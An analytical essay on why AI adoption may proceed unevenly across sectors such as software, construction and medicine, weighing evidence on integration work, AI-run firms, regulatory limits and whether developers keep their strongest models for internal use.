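Faster AI progress would widen the gap between what different sectors' tools can do, even if each sector's wait for upgrades stayed the same. Suppose builders always gain from an upgrade 24 months after software firms. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, software firms' tools can handle tasks 64 times as long as builders' tools can (2⁶). If it doubles every two months, the tasks are 4,096 times as long (2¹²).

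Patel expects automated research to make roughly six years' worth of progress, as much as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, in a single year. If that pace lasted two years, a sector two years behind would be missing advances that once took twelve years. Builders would have to adopt far faster than they do now just to stay as far behind as they are now.

### Can AI do the integration work itself?

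A more capable AI would narrow the gaps in adoption between sectors if it could take over the slow parts of adoption as well as the programming. The evidence that it could is weak so far. AI agents write useful connectors, but OpenAI's agents still usually fail at model-serving code. In Patel's example, a model that can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics still can't replace a video editor.

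Reorganising a hospital ward is more like open-ended research than a maths problem, because no program can quickly grade the result. Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

AI may also have to be in wide use before it can learn work such as reorganising hospital wards. *Lab vs. Life*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, identifies this claim as central to their case. If an AI can learn such work only by doing it in many wards, each advance has to wait for hospitals to adopt the previous one. But if skills from programming carry over, a model could have most of the skills it needs before hospitals start using it.

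First-time adopters would give the clearest evidence of whether AI can speed up its own adoption. A hospital that already uses one model can switch to the next fairly easily, so its progress is weak evidence that AI can do the original integration. The case for self-accelerating adoption would be much stronger if hospitals and builders starting from scratch needed a few weeks instead of years, under the same approval rules and without consultants. A forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025–26. An assistant that a small clinic could set up alone would be a good test of this.

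### Could AI-run firms bypass slow ones?

Slow incumbents might not matter if new companies can replace them. An AI-run firm, in which AI does most of the work and much of the management, would have no old computer systems to connect and few staff to retrain. Before generative AI, younger US factories gained more from AI, while older ones lost the most at first. This indirectly supports the idea, though those factories still had human managers.

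Growth takes time even for a very successful entrant. A company with 1% of a market needs between five and six years to reach half if it doubles its share every year, and more than three and a half years if it triples it. Where hundreds of entrants start together, as they might in translation or advertising, the change could come much sooner.

Entry is also easiest where adoption is already fairly quick. A new design agency needs a website and some customers, while a new hospital needs buildings, licences and patients willing to trust it. A driverless taxi company can bypass existing taxi firms but still needs permission to use the roads. AI-run firms would therefore probably shorten the average lag in adoption more than they would narrow the differences between sectors. Accounting and insurance broking may be exceptions, because their work is mostly digital but established firms can be slow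 to reorganise.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even human-level AI wouldn't necessarily lead to a bureaucracy without people. New firms' market share and hiring would help settle this. If AI-run accountants won a tenth of small-business clients within three years while established firms barely changed, forecasts based on established firms' habits would be too slow. If the new firms kept hiring people at about the usual rate as they grew, Farrell and Shalizi's doubts would look well founded.

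### Do physical and legal limits still bind?

Medicine is the standard example. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check safety. Better AI could still help a great deal within those limits. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials each year, the trials take eight years, and 10 drugs succeed. If AI picks better candidates and 30 succeed, patients eventually get three times as many new drugs, though the trials still take eight years.

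Legal limits can change faster than physical ones. A government could shorten an approval process in a month if it wanted to, but concrete takes time to harden and some side effects take years to appear. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents drugs from being tested in computer simulations. If a regulator let simulations replace a large part of human trials, and the approved drugs proved as safe as before, medicine's lag could fall sharply.

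In physical work, Erdil expects that AI in 2027 will be able to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would be impressive, but building sites are much less predictable. Results from ordinary sites, including breakdowns and the cost of supervision, would be better evidence than a demonstration. History so far also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's side. *AGI is not a milestone* notes that annual growth averaged less than 3% during the Industrial Revolution, and that the period was remarkable because growth continued for decades.

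### Will the leading developer sell its best model?

This assumes that sectors can buy the most capable AI, but developers have sometimes kept their strongest models for internal use. Developers already gain a lot from using AI in their own research. Patel reports that METR, after three months inside Anthropic, found that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the speedup to the company's use of AI.

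Whether a developer sells its computing power or uses it for its own research depends partly on what each use is worth. Suppose a unit of computing earns $1 million a month from customers and would be worth $800,000 to the developer's research. The developer sells it. If better AI researchers raise the research value to $2 million, the developer does better by keeping it, and customers wait. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, describes such a shift, with AI companies moving computing from serving users to training models as self-improvement approaches.

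Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AI can improve itself for years on a fixed supply of chips. If it can, a developer with enough money could stop selling for a while and still pull ahead. If Erdil is right that AI will keep needing more chips, developers are more likely to keep selling, because customers are the obvious source of money to pay for them. Investors could also pay, but they would probably want to see revenue before long.

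Outsiders could follow this by tracking the share of computing that each developer uses to serve customers, and how long the company uses a model internally before releasing it to the public. If that share falls for several quarters while the delay grows, AI research will be moving further ahead of every other domain. If developers keep releasing their best models within a few weeks of first using them, most of the remaining delay will come from the sectors themselves and the rules they work under.
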